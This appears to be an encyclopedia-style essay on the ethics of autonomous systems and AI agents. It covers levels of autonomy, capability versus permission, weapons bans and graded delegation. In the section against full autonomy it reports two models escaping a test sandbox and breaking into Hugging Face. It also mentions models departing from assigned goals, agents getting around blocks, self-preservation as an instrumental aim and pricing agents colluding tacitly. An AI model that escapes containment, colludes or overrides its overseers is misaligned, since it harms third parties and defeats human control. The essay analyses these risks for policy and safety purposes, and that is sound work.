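# The freedom of autonomous systems to act alone or together toward set goals, and its ethics

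## What it means for a machine to be free to act

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses at least some of its own actions toward a goal without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, weapons that pick out and attack targets once someone has switched them on, and software agents, which are programs built around an AI model that can browse websites, write files, send messages and spend money. The system's principal, meaning the person or organisation it acts for, usually gives it a goal beforehand, called a set goal. The system then works out how to reach that goal. The ethical question is how much of this people should leave to a machine whose choices can waste money, damage property or kill.

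Debates about what it means for a machine to be free to act often stall over the word "autonomy". Philosophers, lawyers and engineers use it differently and, according to the University of Queensland's *Autonomy* (2020), talk past one another as a result.

### Two meanings of autonomy

Engineers call a system autonomous if it senses its surroundings and acts in them toward some goal without an operator steering it in real time. Even a simple autopilot that holds course and altitude makes an aircraft autonomous in flight, though people still refuel it and handle the take-off. On the University of Queensland account, a machine is always autonomous *from* someone, *at* some task and to some degree. An aircraft that accepts the instruction "fly from Melbourne to Brisbane" has more autonomy than one whose pilot must enter the coordinates, altitudes and speeds.

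Philosophers define autonomy much more strictly. The word joins the Greek for "self" and "law", and since Immanuel Kant, in the eighteenth century, they have used it to mean choosing the principles one lives by. Kant considered freedom from outside causes only "negative" freedom. An autonomous will obeys laws that it made itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* compares such a will to a state. Citizens are free when they live under laws they made themselves, for instance by voting, while a colony living under a foreign power's laws lacks autonomy.

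A machine with a set goal may choose how to pursue it, but it does not choose the goal itself. Suppose a shopkeeper tells a purchasing agent to keep the shelves stocked and spend no more than $3,000 a week. The agent picks the suppliers, quantities and delivery days without supervision, so an engineer would call it autonomous. A Kantian would say it has no autonomy, because it had no part in deciding that the shelves should be full or what the spending limit should be. SAE International (2021), the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, avoids the word "autonomous" for cars partly because even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands, and so do not govern themselves.

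Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, describe the gap as one between the "how" and the "what". In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, a programmer decides what earns a reward and the system discovers how to earn it. The system therefore chooses its means but not its goals, though the vaguer the set goal, the more a choice of means looks like a choice of goals. Some robots that Pianca and Santucci discuss have a set goal as general as "be curious", and they find their own tasks in pursuit of it. Similarly, an agent told to "make money" could open a business or close one as a means to that goal. Such systems still cannot choose their *final* goals. Pianca and Santucci reserve the term "full autonomy" for that ability, which they regarded in 2022 as entirely hypothetical.

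Autonomy may also come in degrees. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, borrows three measures from the philosopher Margaret Boden: how far a system's own past experience has shaped its behaviour, how far that behaviour arises from within the system rather than from an outside design, and how far the system can reflect on its own workings and change them. Wheeler thinks full autonomy also requires the ability to arrive at a life-plan and revise it in light of experience. The purchasing agent might partly meet the first measure if it learns which suppliers deliver late, but it has no life-plan. Yet Wheeler suggests that machines like it may be the more pressing worry, because people are already handing control to them.

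### Capability and permission

SAE International notes that robotics researchers have long used "autonomous" for systems with the "ability and authority" to make decisions independently. Ability is what a system can do without help, while authority is what it may do without asking. Workplaces routinely separate the two. A new buyer, for example, may be able to negotiate a contract but still need a manager's signature on it.

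Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned this into a procedure at ExxonMobil. They grade a system's capability from 1 to 5 and treat the grade as the upper limit on its permission. They then set the permission level at or below that limit, depending on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it and who would be accountable. One of their systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and run a whole repair, so its capability grade is 4, but its permission level is 3, which means a person must approve the consequential steps, because an ill-judged repair can corrupt other data downstream. Another system helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision but is allowed only to advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is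 down the well. These are a company's accounts of its own software. They are good evidence that an organisation can separate capability from permission, but weaker evidence that it chose the right levels.

A modest system can also have a lot of freedom if its scope is narrow. Scope is the range of actions, tools and places that people have authorised for the task. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised all day without causing concern.

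Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how much freedom people grant AI agents, using millions of interactions, some with the company's coding agent Claude Code and some through the interface that outside developers use. According to Anthropic's update on the findings, the time Claude Code worked before stopping in the longest sessions rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across releases of new models, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models are not the whole explanation and that existing ones could do more alone than they currently do. Running time is a crude measure of freedom, since a slow job also takes long, but the inference fits the distinction between capability and permission, because people can permit a system to do more without it becoming more capable.

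### Five levels in one shop

A level of autonomy is how much a system may do before a person must direct, approve or review it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, each named after the role it leaves to the user. The paper uses the example of an agent writing a research report, though a purchasing agent would work just as well. The AI model, tools, surroundings and request stay the same at every level, so only the design varies.

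At Level 1 the user is an operator. The shopkeeper checks the shelves, decides what is running low and opens the wholesaler's website herself. The agent may suggest a search or compare two prices, but it buys nothing unless she tells it to.

At Level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a restocking plan and she edits it. She orders the bread herself, because she knows the baker, and leaves the tinned goods to the agent. If she sees the wrong beans going into the basket, she can take over and finish the order.

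At Level 3, the shopkeeper is a consultant. The agent plans and runs the whole week's restocking and asks her for information it lacks, such as whether the school holidays change what sells. She can pause it and ask for changes, but she may not be able to alter the order herself.

At Level 4, the user is an approver. The agent contacts her only when it is stuck or reaches a step she marked in advance, such as a new supplier's login page or any order above $500. It picks the brands itself and asks her to approve them, whereas a Level 3 agent would ask which brands her customers like. Feng and colleagues worry that a user at this level who has lost touch with the work may approve whatever arrives.

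At Level 5, the user is an observer. If one wholesaler runs out of rice, the agent finds another, pays and carries on. The user can read the log, but her only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything down, so she cannot cancel the rice and keep the milk.

The goal and the budget are the same at all five levels, and the underlying model could be too. The shop can also use different levels for different products. The shopkeeper might leave the milk entirely to the agent and choose the wine together with it.

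On any such scale, a level describes the role that designers intend for the user, which may not be what the user does. At Level 3 of SAE International's separate scale for cars, the car drives but may ask a person to take over, and someone who has improperly fallen asleep at the wheel still counts as the person ready to do so. Measuring the level is also a problem. Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent first with no help, then with more and more, and assigning the level at which it succeeds. An agent that passes every task alone would be placed at Level 5 because of what it can do, although Feng and colleagues themselves argue that autonomy should not be inferred from capability.

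Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare several other scales in *Defining AI Agents*. One, from the OECD, separates systems that wait for a person's approval from those that act unless a person steps in. While the shopkeeper sleeps, the first kind would leave her order in the basket until she wakes up, whereas the second would place it.

Products on the market cover the whole range. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and placed them on the five-level scale:

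| Type of agent | Number | Usual level |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business platforms, while a customer designs an agent | 13 | 1 to 2 |
| The same platforms, once the agent is running | 13 | often 3 to 5 |

The business platforms are hard to classify because a person carefully sets the triggers and limits, but afterwards an incoming email or a database change can start the agent with nobody involved in the task. The level of autonomy can also vary within a single product. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ranged from level 2 to level 4 and required approval at a checkout, whereas Perplexity's Comet browser ran at levels 4 to 5 and went ahead once a user had started it.

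The sample is skewed toward more autonomous agents, because Staufer and colleagues included only those that could work at Level 2 or above. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents' behaviour. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that run on their own had no documented way, though they may have an undocumented one. Feng and colleagues assume that the user has an off switch and can find it even at Level 5, the most autonomous level they describe.

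### Acting together

So far the shop has had one agent. In joint action, several systems produce a result together, and this can happen in three ways.

People can assign work to a team of agents. In both ExxonMobil systems, a supervising agent receives the request and passes parts of it to specialised agents. In the data-repair system, each specialised agent rates a 3 for capability but the assembled team rates a 4, so Zheng and colleagues insist on grading the team as a whole. Teams also complicate the idea of a "user". Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the request, human or machine, so one agent may approve another's work. They add that a team of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only Level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer it.

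Separate systems can also adjust to one another. Suppose the wholesaler uses a pricing agent that raises the price of rice whenever orders pick up on a Friday. The shop's agent learns to order on Wednesday, and the pricing agent then moves its increase to Tuesday. Each agent serves its own principal, and nobody set them up to work together, but the price of rice now results from how they respond to each other.

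Autonomous systems can also cooperate without anyone arranging it. Wheeler describes a computer simulation by Craig Reynolds in which each virtual bird follows three rules: keep some distance from nearby birds, don't stray too far from them, and match their speed. The birds form a flock and hold it together around obstacles, although no rule specifies a flock and no bird leads. Reynolds was hoping for flocks, so the simulation shows only that local rules are enough to produce order. In a market, agents might produce order that no principal asked for. The pricing agents of rival shops could each find that undercutting the others never pays for long, and settle at high prices without exchanging a message. Economists call this tacit collusion.

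### Control and accountability

Control is the ability to direct, stop or correct a system before or while it acts. Accountability is the obligation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, such as blame, punishment or paying compensation. In the shop, it is easy to have one without the other, although people tend to assume that the two go together.

Suppose the agent runs at Level 5 and, at three in the morning, orders 400 cartons of yoghurt, within budget. The shopkeeper is asleep, but even if she had been awake, she could have intervened only by shutting the agent down. If her contract with the wholesaler makes her liable for whatever the agent orders, she still has to pay the invoice and answer to customers who wanted bread, so she is accountable for an order she had no control over that night.

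Now suppose a technician at the company that sells the agent sees the order go through. The technician can pause any customer's agent with a click but chooses to leave this one running. If the sales contract puts all losses on the shop and nobody asks who was on duty, the technician had control but no accountability.

Real products divide control in this way. With HubSpot's Breeze, one of the agents in the Index, a business configures the agent, HubSpot runs the platform and OpenAI supplies the model. Staufer and colleagues point out that neither the platform operator nor the business can fully control or see what the other contributes. Zheng and colleagues would hold the organisation that delegated the authority accountable, which is clear enough within one company but harder to apply across three. In some cases, blame may seem called for even though no person meets the usual conditions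 for it, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about how much freedom to grant. Some would not build fully autonomous systems at all. Some would grant freedom gradually. Others would let capable systems act, and worry more about what is lost by holding them back. A fourth group argues that some systems could be responsible for what they do, or be owed freedom. The four groups disagree about whether a set goal limits what a free system will do, what changes when systems act together, whether human supervisors can keep control, and who is responsible for harm.

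## The case against full autonomy

People who oppose full autonomy usually accept a good deal of partial autonomy, such as an agent that reorders a shop's milk. They object to systems over which people keep no control, for three independent reasons. The first is that the danger to people grows as they give up more control. The second is that some decisions belong to people, however well a machine might make them. The third is that a flat ban is easier to write and enforce than a scale of permissions. Each reason rules out a slightly different set of machines.

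### Risk and ceded control

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against developing such agents because of the danger they pose. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They define fully autonomous agents as "systems capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". Their five levels of autonomy are based on how much the AI model controls the running of the program, whereas those of Feng and colleagues are based on the user's role.

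To find out what is at stake at each level, they collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. From these they drew 14 values that agents might serve or damage, including privacy, efficiency, fairness and truthfulness, and judged how each one fares as autonomy increases. Their judgements on accuracy and safety run as follows:

| Level | What the model decides | Accuracy | Safety |
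|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Errors that people can easily check and fix | Clear limits and full human oversight |
| Router | Which of two or more set paths to follow | Wrong turns that people can trace and reverse | Limited, contained risks |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Visible failures that may take expertise to fix | Harmful combinations of tools |
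| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take and when to stop | Errors that build on each other and get harder to spot | Interactions that nobody can predict or prevent |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Action on fictional scenarios, with no chance of correction | Unlimited potential for harm |

They also find that privacy and security risks rise with each level of autonomy. The effects on efficiency and assistance to the user are mixed, because a more autonomous agent can save more work but also cause bigger problems.

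Only agents at the top of the five levels can write and run any program. At the other four levels, up to the multi-step agent, developers control the code that the agent can reach, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. Suppose a shop's purchasing agent can only search, order and pay. If a wholesaler's website blocks it, it has to try another wholesaler or give up. A top-level agent could write a program to get around the block, and the developers may never have thought to forbid that.

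Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms. They support the claim about harms better than the claim about benefits, since their own table lists complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on environmental problems as benefits of fully autonomous agents. The table is also based on their judgement rather than on accident counts at each level of autonomy, so it can't show how steeply risk rises or whether it jumps at the top. If risk rose a little with each level, that would justify caution at every level but give no special reason to ban the highest. The argument for a ban therefore rests on the claim that an agent free to write its own code may be able to override the people in charge of it.

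They support the claim with a case from 1980, when American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and only people comparing one warning system with another discovered the mistake. The case is a good example of what people can add, though they had a second source of information and enough time to check it.

A more recent case comes closer to what Mitchell and colleagues feared. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, during a test, then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The Indian Express reported in *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, called the breach a wake-up call about agents that cheat and deceive in pursuit of goals nobody intended.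 Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, replied that software has no purposes apart from the specifications, incentives and tests that its developers chose. She blamed weak containment and wanted compulsory testing, incident reporting and liability. Those remedies would apply to agents at every level of autonomy, so if Dignum is right, there is less reason to single out fully autonomous ones.

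Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach the same conclusion from a different definition. They borrow a three-level scale in which a system first pursues set objectives, then adapts to changes around it, and finally develops its own objectives. They define full autonomy as the third level without responsible human oversight. They give 12 arguments against it, including human extinction, hidden reasoning, job losses and blind trust. They reject any expiry date for the ban because some of these dangers would remain however good the technology became.

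One of the weaker arguments relies on an OECD count of AI incidents reported in the international press, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then climbed past 600 after February 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. Use of AI and press interest in it also rose sharply at the same time, and hardly any of the systems involved could have set their own objectives, so the count is weak evidence about full autonomy. Adewumi and colleagues think that weapons at the second level, which adapt but keep the objectives people gave them, would already threaten humanity's existence without responsible oversight. If so, the danger comes from the lack of oversight, and the ability to choose objectives matters less than their definition of full autonomy suggests.

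They also respond to the complaint that human involvement slows progress, arguing that removing people from the work would make them redundant and reduce their sense of worth. That may be true, but it is a separate concern from safety, because it would also count against a perfectly safe machine. They leave it to developers and others in each field to define responsible oversight.

### Systems that predict but do not act

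In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding the dangers of autonomous action by building powerful AI that doesn't act. Their system, Scientist AI, would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing any goal in it. They argue that nobody yet knows how to give a highly capable agent goals that rule out harmful behaviour, and that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal. Because the probability of catastrophe is unknown but the damage could extend to human extinction, they apply the precautionary principle, under which such agents should not be built until there is good reason to think them safe.

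Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI has two parts. One proposes theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. They think it could help scientists form hypotheses and design experiments, check the actions that other AI agents propose, and help researchers learn how to build still more capable systems safely.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI predictor could avoid picking up goals by accident. Today's models learn partly by imitating human writing, including writing about what people want. The predictor would instead treat most text as a claim that someone made. For example, it would store "someone wrote that the bridge is safe" and separately estimate whether the bridge is safe. It would also never be rewarded for what happens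 after it answers. A system rewarded whenever its election forecasts came true might learn to publish forecasts that swing elections. Training on a fixed set of data removes that incentive.

In their notation, *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the system's probability for a statement *y* in a context *x*. Training pushes *Q* toward the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from given assumptions and updating on all the data. A guardrail then compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it keeps quiet, and withholds the answer when

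log (odds of harm if released ÷ odds of harm if withheld) > *α*,

where *α* is a limit that people choose. Suppose the chance of some harm is 1 in 1,000 if the system stays silent and 1 in 100 if it answers. The odds rise about tenfold, which gives a natural logarithm of about 2.3. With *α* set at 2 the system would give no answer, and with *α* at 3 it would.

They then prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind this guardrail. To do serious damage, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are extremely rare among the predictors training could produce, and that nothing in the training favours them. The proof assumes both points, and whether they would hold for a real system is an open question. There is also no finished method for filing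 text as claims, only a list of requirements. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

A more basic difficulty is that anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent by asking it what one should do to achieve a goal, doing it, reporting the result and asking again, as Bengio and colleagues described in 2025. In their own design, separate code that people can audit supplies any ability to act. A shopkeeper could use the predictor to learn that the rice will probably run out by Friday, but someone or something still has to order more. If she connects it to an ordering program, she is back to deciding how much that program may do without her. The design might make her decision safer, since an honest predictor would be checking each order. The governments of Canada and Germany have found the idea promising enough to back LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build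 Scientist AI, with C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

### Decisions that belong to people

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wanted an argument against full autonomy that, unlike arguments from risk, would not weaken as machines became safer. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions, and he was dismayed when some psychiatrists took it as a step toward automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain things, whether or not they can. He distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculating an answer from rules, from choosing, which takes judgement that people acquire by living a human life among other people. He therefore objected to replacing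 a judge or a therapist with a computer, because their work calls for respect and understanding toward the person in front of them.

Opponents of autonomous weapons make a similar argument about killing. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a human has judged the attack legitimate. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator for unlawful killings, raised the same concern with governments in 2013. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, distinguish this argument from concerns about accuracy. The laws of war require an attacker to tell soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm, and better machines might one day do both. According to the dignity argument, a machine's decision to kill would still violate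 the victim's dignity, even if the victim was a lawful target and the machine made no mistake.

The International Committee of the Red Cross gives the argument some legal basis by citing the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to humanity and public conscience. It also notes that states have often banned weapons on ethical grounds first and written the law afterwards.

There are good objections to the dignity argument. Artillery shells and landmines kill people whom nobody has looked at, let alone judged as individuals, so if dignity requires individual judgement, much of ordinary warfare already violates it. A defender can reply that a gun crew at least chose the place and moment of an attack, while the user of an autonomous weapon may know neither. But that is a difference of degree. Israel officially rejects the premise that weapons make decisions. In a 2018 statement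 that Taddeo and Blanchard quote, its delegation insisted that weapons do not "decide" anything, because the people who use them always do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. If so, insisting on a human decision could lead to more civilian deaths, and people who hold the dignity view have to say how many they would accept.

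The dignity argument is most persuasive against weapons that select human targets. It applies little to weapons that shoot down incoming missiles, and even less to an agent that orders groceries unsupervised, since that harms nobody's dignity. The argument therefore supports a ban on certain decisions, at any level of autonomy, but not a ban on full autonomy everywhere. Trumbull (2026), in *An ethicist's take*, applies a related idea to software after the Hugging Face breach, proposing that companies and policymakers decide in advance what agents may not treat as a tool. Such a list could include other people's computers, whatever the agent's task.

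### A ban on autonomous weapons

A ban is attractive in practice because it is simple to apply. If no weapon may select a person to attack, a commander, manufacturer or court only has to determine whether a given weapon does so. A rule that allows "appropriate" autonomy according to the circumstances lets every army judge its own weapons appropriate. Weapons are the best test of this reasoning because governments have spent more than a decade trying to agree on a rule for them.

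They began by disagreeing about what they were discussing. Taddeo and Blanchard found 12 official definitions from states and international bodies. Consider an imaginary drone that finds and attacks its own targets while an operator can still call it back. Whether a ban would cover it depends heavily on the definition:

| Source of definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Would it cover the drone? |
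|---|---|---|
| Red Cross, 2016 | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes |
| Norway, 2017 | It finds and attacks targets with no operator intervening, outside tight limits of place and time | Yes, if it roams widely |
| Netherlands, 2017 | It selects and attacks targets, and nobody can stop the attack after launch | No |
| France, 2016 | It has no link of any kind to the chain of command | No |
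| China, 2018 | It has five features, one being that nobody can switch it off | No |
| United Kingdom, 2018 | It understands "higher-level intent and direction" | Probably not |

France added that such weapons did not yet exist. A state that adopts a definition of this kind can support a ban without giving up anything it owns or plans to build. Taddeo and Blanchard cite the campaign group Article 36, which complained that Britain's promise not to develop such weapons sounded progressive but did not constrain the country.

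The states and organisations that want a treaty have moved away from a single ban on "full autonomy". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked governments to spend one year negotiating a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Red Cross would prohibit weapons whose effects are unpredictable and weapons that directly target people, and restrict the others. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. Whether a weapon targets people is fairly clear, but even these proposed bans depend partly on predictability and meaningful control, which are matters of degree.

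Opponents of a new treaty on autonomous weapons say it isn't needed. The laws of war already apply to these weapons, and some governments consider those laws adequate. Major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a few states can block what most of the others want.

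The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a United Nations resolution calling for negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 that spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference. The conference did not agree to negotiate one, but gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an "instrument" and then recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, although the Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. Anews reported that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

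The experts had already agreed on the elements of a possible instrument before the conference began, so the difficulty of wording a ban was no longer the only obstacle, and perhaps not the main one. Powerful states did not want to be bound, and they might have resisted a compulsory sliding scale just as firmly.

A ban looks harder to enforce than to draft. The same convention bans blinding lasers, which an inspector can recognise by examining the device. Autonomy, however, may be a software setting, so a drone could wait for an operator's approval one day and attack without it the next, with no visible change. Anews notes that public information often does not show how far people were involved in a particular attack. A treaty could require armies to keep records, but enforcement would then depend on access to those records, which armies have obvious reasons to refuse. On this evidence, a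 ban is easier to state than a scale only if it prohibits something specific, such as attacks on people, and it is not clearly easier to enforce.

### Which systems the definition covers

The same trouble affects software. Critics can object that "fully autonomous" describes either products that programmers already use every day or nothing at all.

Mitchell and colleagues invite the objection by giving two versions of their definition. Their table of levels defines a fully autonomous agent as one that "creates & executes new code", which coding agents do routinely. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise describes fully autonomous systems as ones that write and run code on their own. Under this version, the ban would cover an agent that writes ten lines of code, runs them in a sandbox and shows its user the result. Feng and colleagues might place that agent as low as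 Level 2. Yet the ban would miss a Level 5 purchasing agent that spends money unsupervised using only ready-made tools.

The version in the text adds the words "beyond predefined constraints". Taken literally, that may exclude every system, since every program runs on a computer with limits. Adewumi and colleagues face a similar problem, because it is doubtful that any system develops its own final objectives. They reply that reconsidering one's goals is a mark of intelligence and that, in tests, advanced models have departed from the goals people gave them. Those results are a reason to worry, but a model that drops an instruction to pursue another aim it picked up in training has not clearly chosen a final goal for itself. The definition of "agent" is also unsettled. Lassiter and Bent point out that OpenAI defines agents by their ability to accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic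 defines them by the model's control over its own process.

A reading that avoids both extremes is that a system is fully autonomous if it can use code to remove or get around the limits people set for it, and nobody can reliably stop it. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' main concern, that agents could override human control. An ordinary coding agent in a secure sandbox would not qualify, but it might if someone gave it the power to change the sandbox and switch off the monitoring. Such systems have existed, since the models that broke into Hugging Face got out of their sandbox, at least for a while.

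Under this revised definition, full autonomy is a property of the whole arrangement, including the permissions and the containment, so a developer may discover only afterwards that the containment was too weak. A law could hardly ban companies from building something they can't recognise in advance, but it could require them to test the limits on the agent, keep a working way to override it and prove that it can't disable either. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend reliable overrides, clear boundaries and new methods of checking that agents stay inside them.

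Many people who use coding agents want something similar. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports what developers said they would want before giving their agents more autonomy. In two-thirds of the answers, developers asked for reliable work, and in 59% they asked for firm limits, visible actions or changes that a person could undo. One developer wanted an assurance that "every change could be cleanly reverted when something goes wrong".

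## The case for granting freedom by degrees

Developers who would give an agent more work if they could undo its changes already treat freedom as a matter of degree. On this view, what a system may do without asking should depend on how reliable it has been, how much damage a mistake could cause, and how easily someone could correct it. Nobody has to decide once and for all whether the system deserves trust. A shopkeeper can let her purchasing agent reorder milk for a few months, see how it does, and then decide whether to let it choose which cheeses to stock.

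How much an agent should be left to do alone depends on both its reliability and the stakes. Suppose the agent gets one order in a hundred wrong, and a wrong order wastes everything spent on it. On a $40 milk order the expected loss is 40 cents, which is less than the shopkeeper's time is worth, so she can leave the order to the agent. On a $40,000 contract for new freezers the agent is just as reliable, but the expected loss is $400, so she should spend half an hour reading the contract first.

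*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats the ease of undoing a mistake as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. In the paper's example, an agent in a government office can add a pending note to a case file, and a caseworker can amend the note later. If the agent submits the finished filing, reversing it takes a formal cancellation or an appeal, and an official's signature on the submission would not make that any easier. Approval and reversibility are therefore separate protections, and a designer who has less of one can rely more on the other. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings for staff can run almost unsupervised, because it cannot alter any official record. An agent that sends formal notices can still be useful if an official triggers every step.

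### The parts of a graded grant

Granting freedom by degrees requires a scope, a maximum level of autonomy, points at which the system must ask, and a rule for changing the maximum. For the shop, the scope might be buying groceries from three wholesalers with an account holding $3,000. The maximum might be Level 4, with the shopkeeper as approver.

An agent can be made to stop and ask in two ways. Safin and Balta call a fixed pause a checkpoint. It comes at the same step however confident the agent is, such as before any order above $500. In an escalation, the agent decides to stop, perhaps because a wholesaler's page lists the same rice at two prices. Auditors can easily verify that a checkpoint exists, but it catches only problems that somebody foresaw. Escalation can catch the rest if the agent detects that it can't handle the situation, which an unreliable agent may well fail to do.

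*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind, is the most detailed proposal for adjusting how much freedom an agent is allowed. In their view, whoever delegates a task also hands over authority and has to settle who is responsible for the result. They separate an agent's reputation, which is its public record, from trust, which is the standard a particular principal sets for a particular job. An agent with an excellent reputation may still fall short of the standard for a dangerous job.

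An agent's authority then depends on its record. An agent that has earned little trust gets a cap on the value of its transactions and compulsory oversight, while one with a strong record works with little interference. Routine, reversible jobs can carry standing permission. In a hospital or a power grid, permission would last only as long as the task, and a person might have to approve it each time. An agent that passes part of a job to another may pass on only the permissions needed for that part. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour, a "circuit breaker" cancels its permissions and those of every agent working under it.

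Tomašev and colleagues would also allow delegation only if someone can check the result. If a task is too subjective or too expensive to check, the system should keep splitting it until each piece can be checked. This works well for a request to list last March's twenty best-selling products, but poorly for a request to make the shop more welcoming, because every piece could pass its check and the shop could still feel cold. These safeguards also cost money, so they would let short, predictable, low-stakes jobs skip them.

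### Who sets the ceiling

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates. Each certificate is a digital document stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model and set of tools in a particular setting. To get one, a developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent will stay at or below the level claimed. The certifier, which might be a government institute or a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, runs private tests and then either issues the certificate or asks for a better agent or a better case. A new tool or setting invalidates the certificate, although a minor change could get a quicker review.

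This kind of certificate would not show how well an agent works. A Level 3 agent could keep its certificate while consulting the shopkeeper about the wrong things. Feng and colleagues themselves point out that a Level 4 agent may be about as risky as a Level 5 one if the only difference between them is a single easy approval. Renewal could also become a burden, because developers constantly change models and tools.

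Zheng and colleagues, at ExxonMobil, leave it to the organisation to decide how much autonomy an agent gets, but say it should never grant more than it is prepared to be accountable for. Reviewers start at the highest level of autonomy the system's capability allows and move down until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at the lowest level, where a person starts every task, the developers have to redesign the application.

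The nicknames for the five levels describe what people keep for themselves: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". The likely cause of a failure also changes as the level rises. At "eyes on", the likely cause is an unwanted action by the agent, which a supervisor can usually reverse. At "mind on", nobody supervises the individual steps, so failures more often come from the goals and limits that people wrote beforehand. At "mind off", they come from the policy that handed over the authority. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay on the first three levels.

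The accountability cap requires an organisation to state in advance which failures it will answer for. It works best when the organisation would itself suffer the loss, as ExxonMobil would if an agent corrupted its drilling data. It is much weaker when the losses would fall on outsiders. A small company might accept accountability for an agent that could do more damage than the company could pay for, and the people at risk would have no say. An outside certifier has a clear advantage in those cases.

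### Rules written for the models

Developers also try to teach their models when to act and when to ask. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) addressed model mistakes partly by instructing models to control side effects, stay within bounds, express uncertainty and give users what they need to decide for themselves. The company reorganised the document in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

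OpenAI still sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection of the spec covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want, so a model may have to infer some of what it is allowed to do. If the shopkeeper has approved the same oat milk eleven weeks in a row, an agent can reasonably suppose that she wants it in the twelfth, but it is much less clear that she would want a year's contract for it.

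The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the new text gives too little help with cases like the contract. The main new criticism in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, is that many of the added examples have answers so obvious that readers learn nothing from them about difficult cases. Mowshowitz otherwise finds the document close to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

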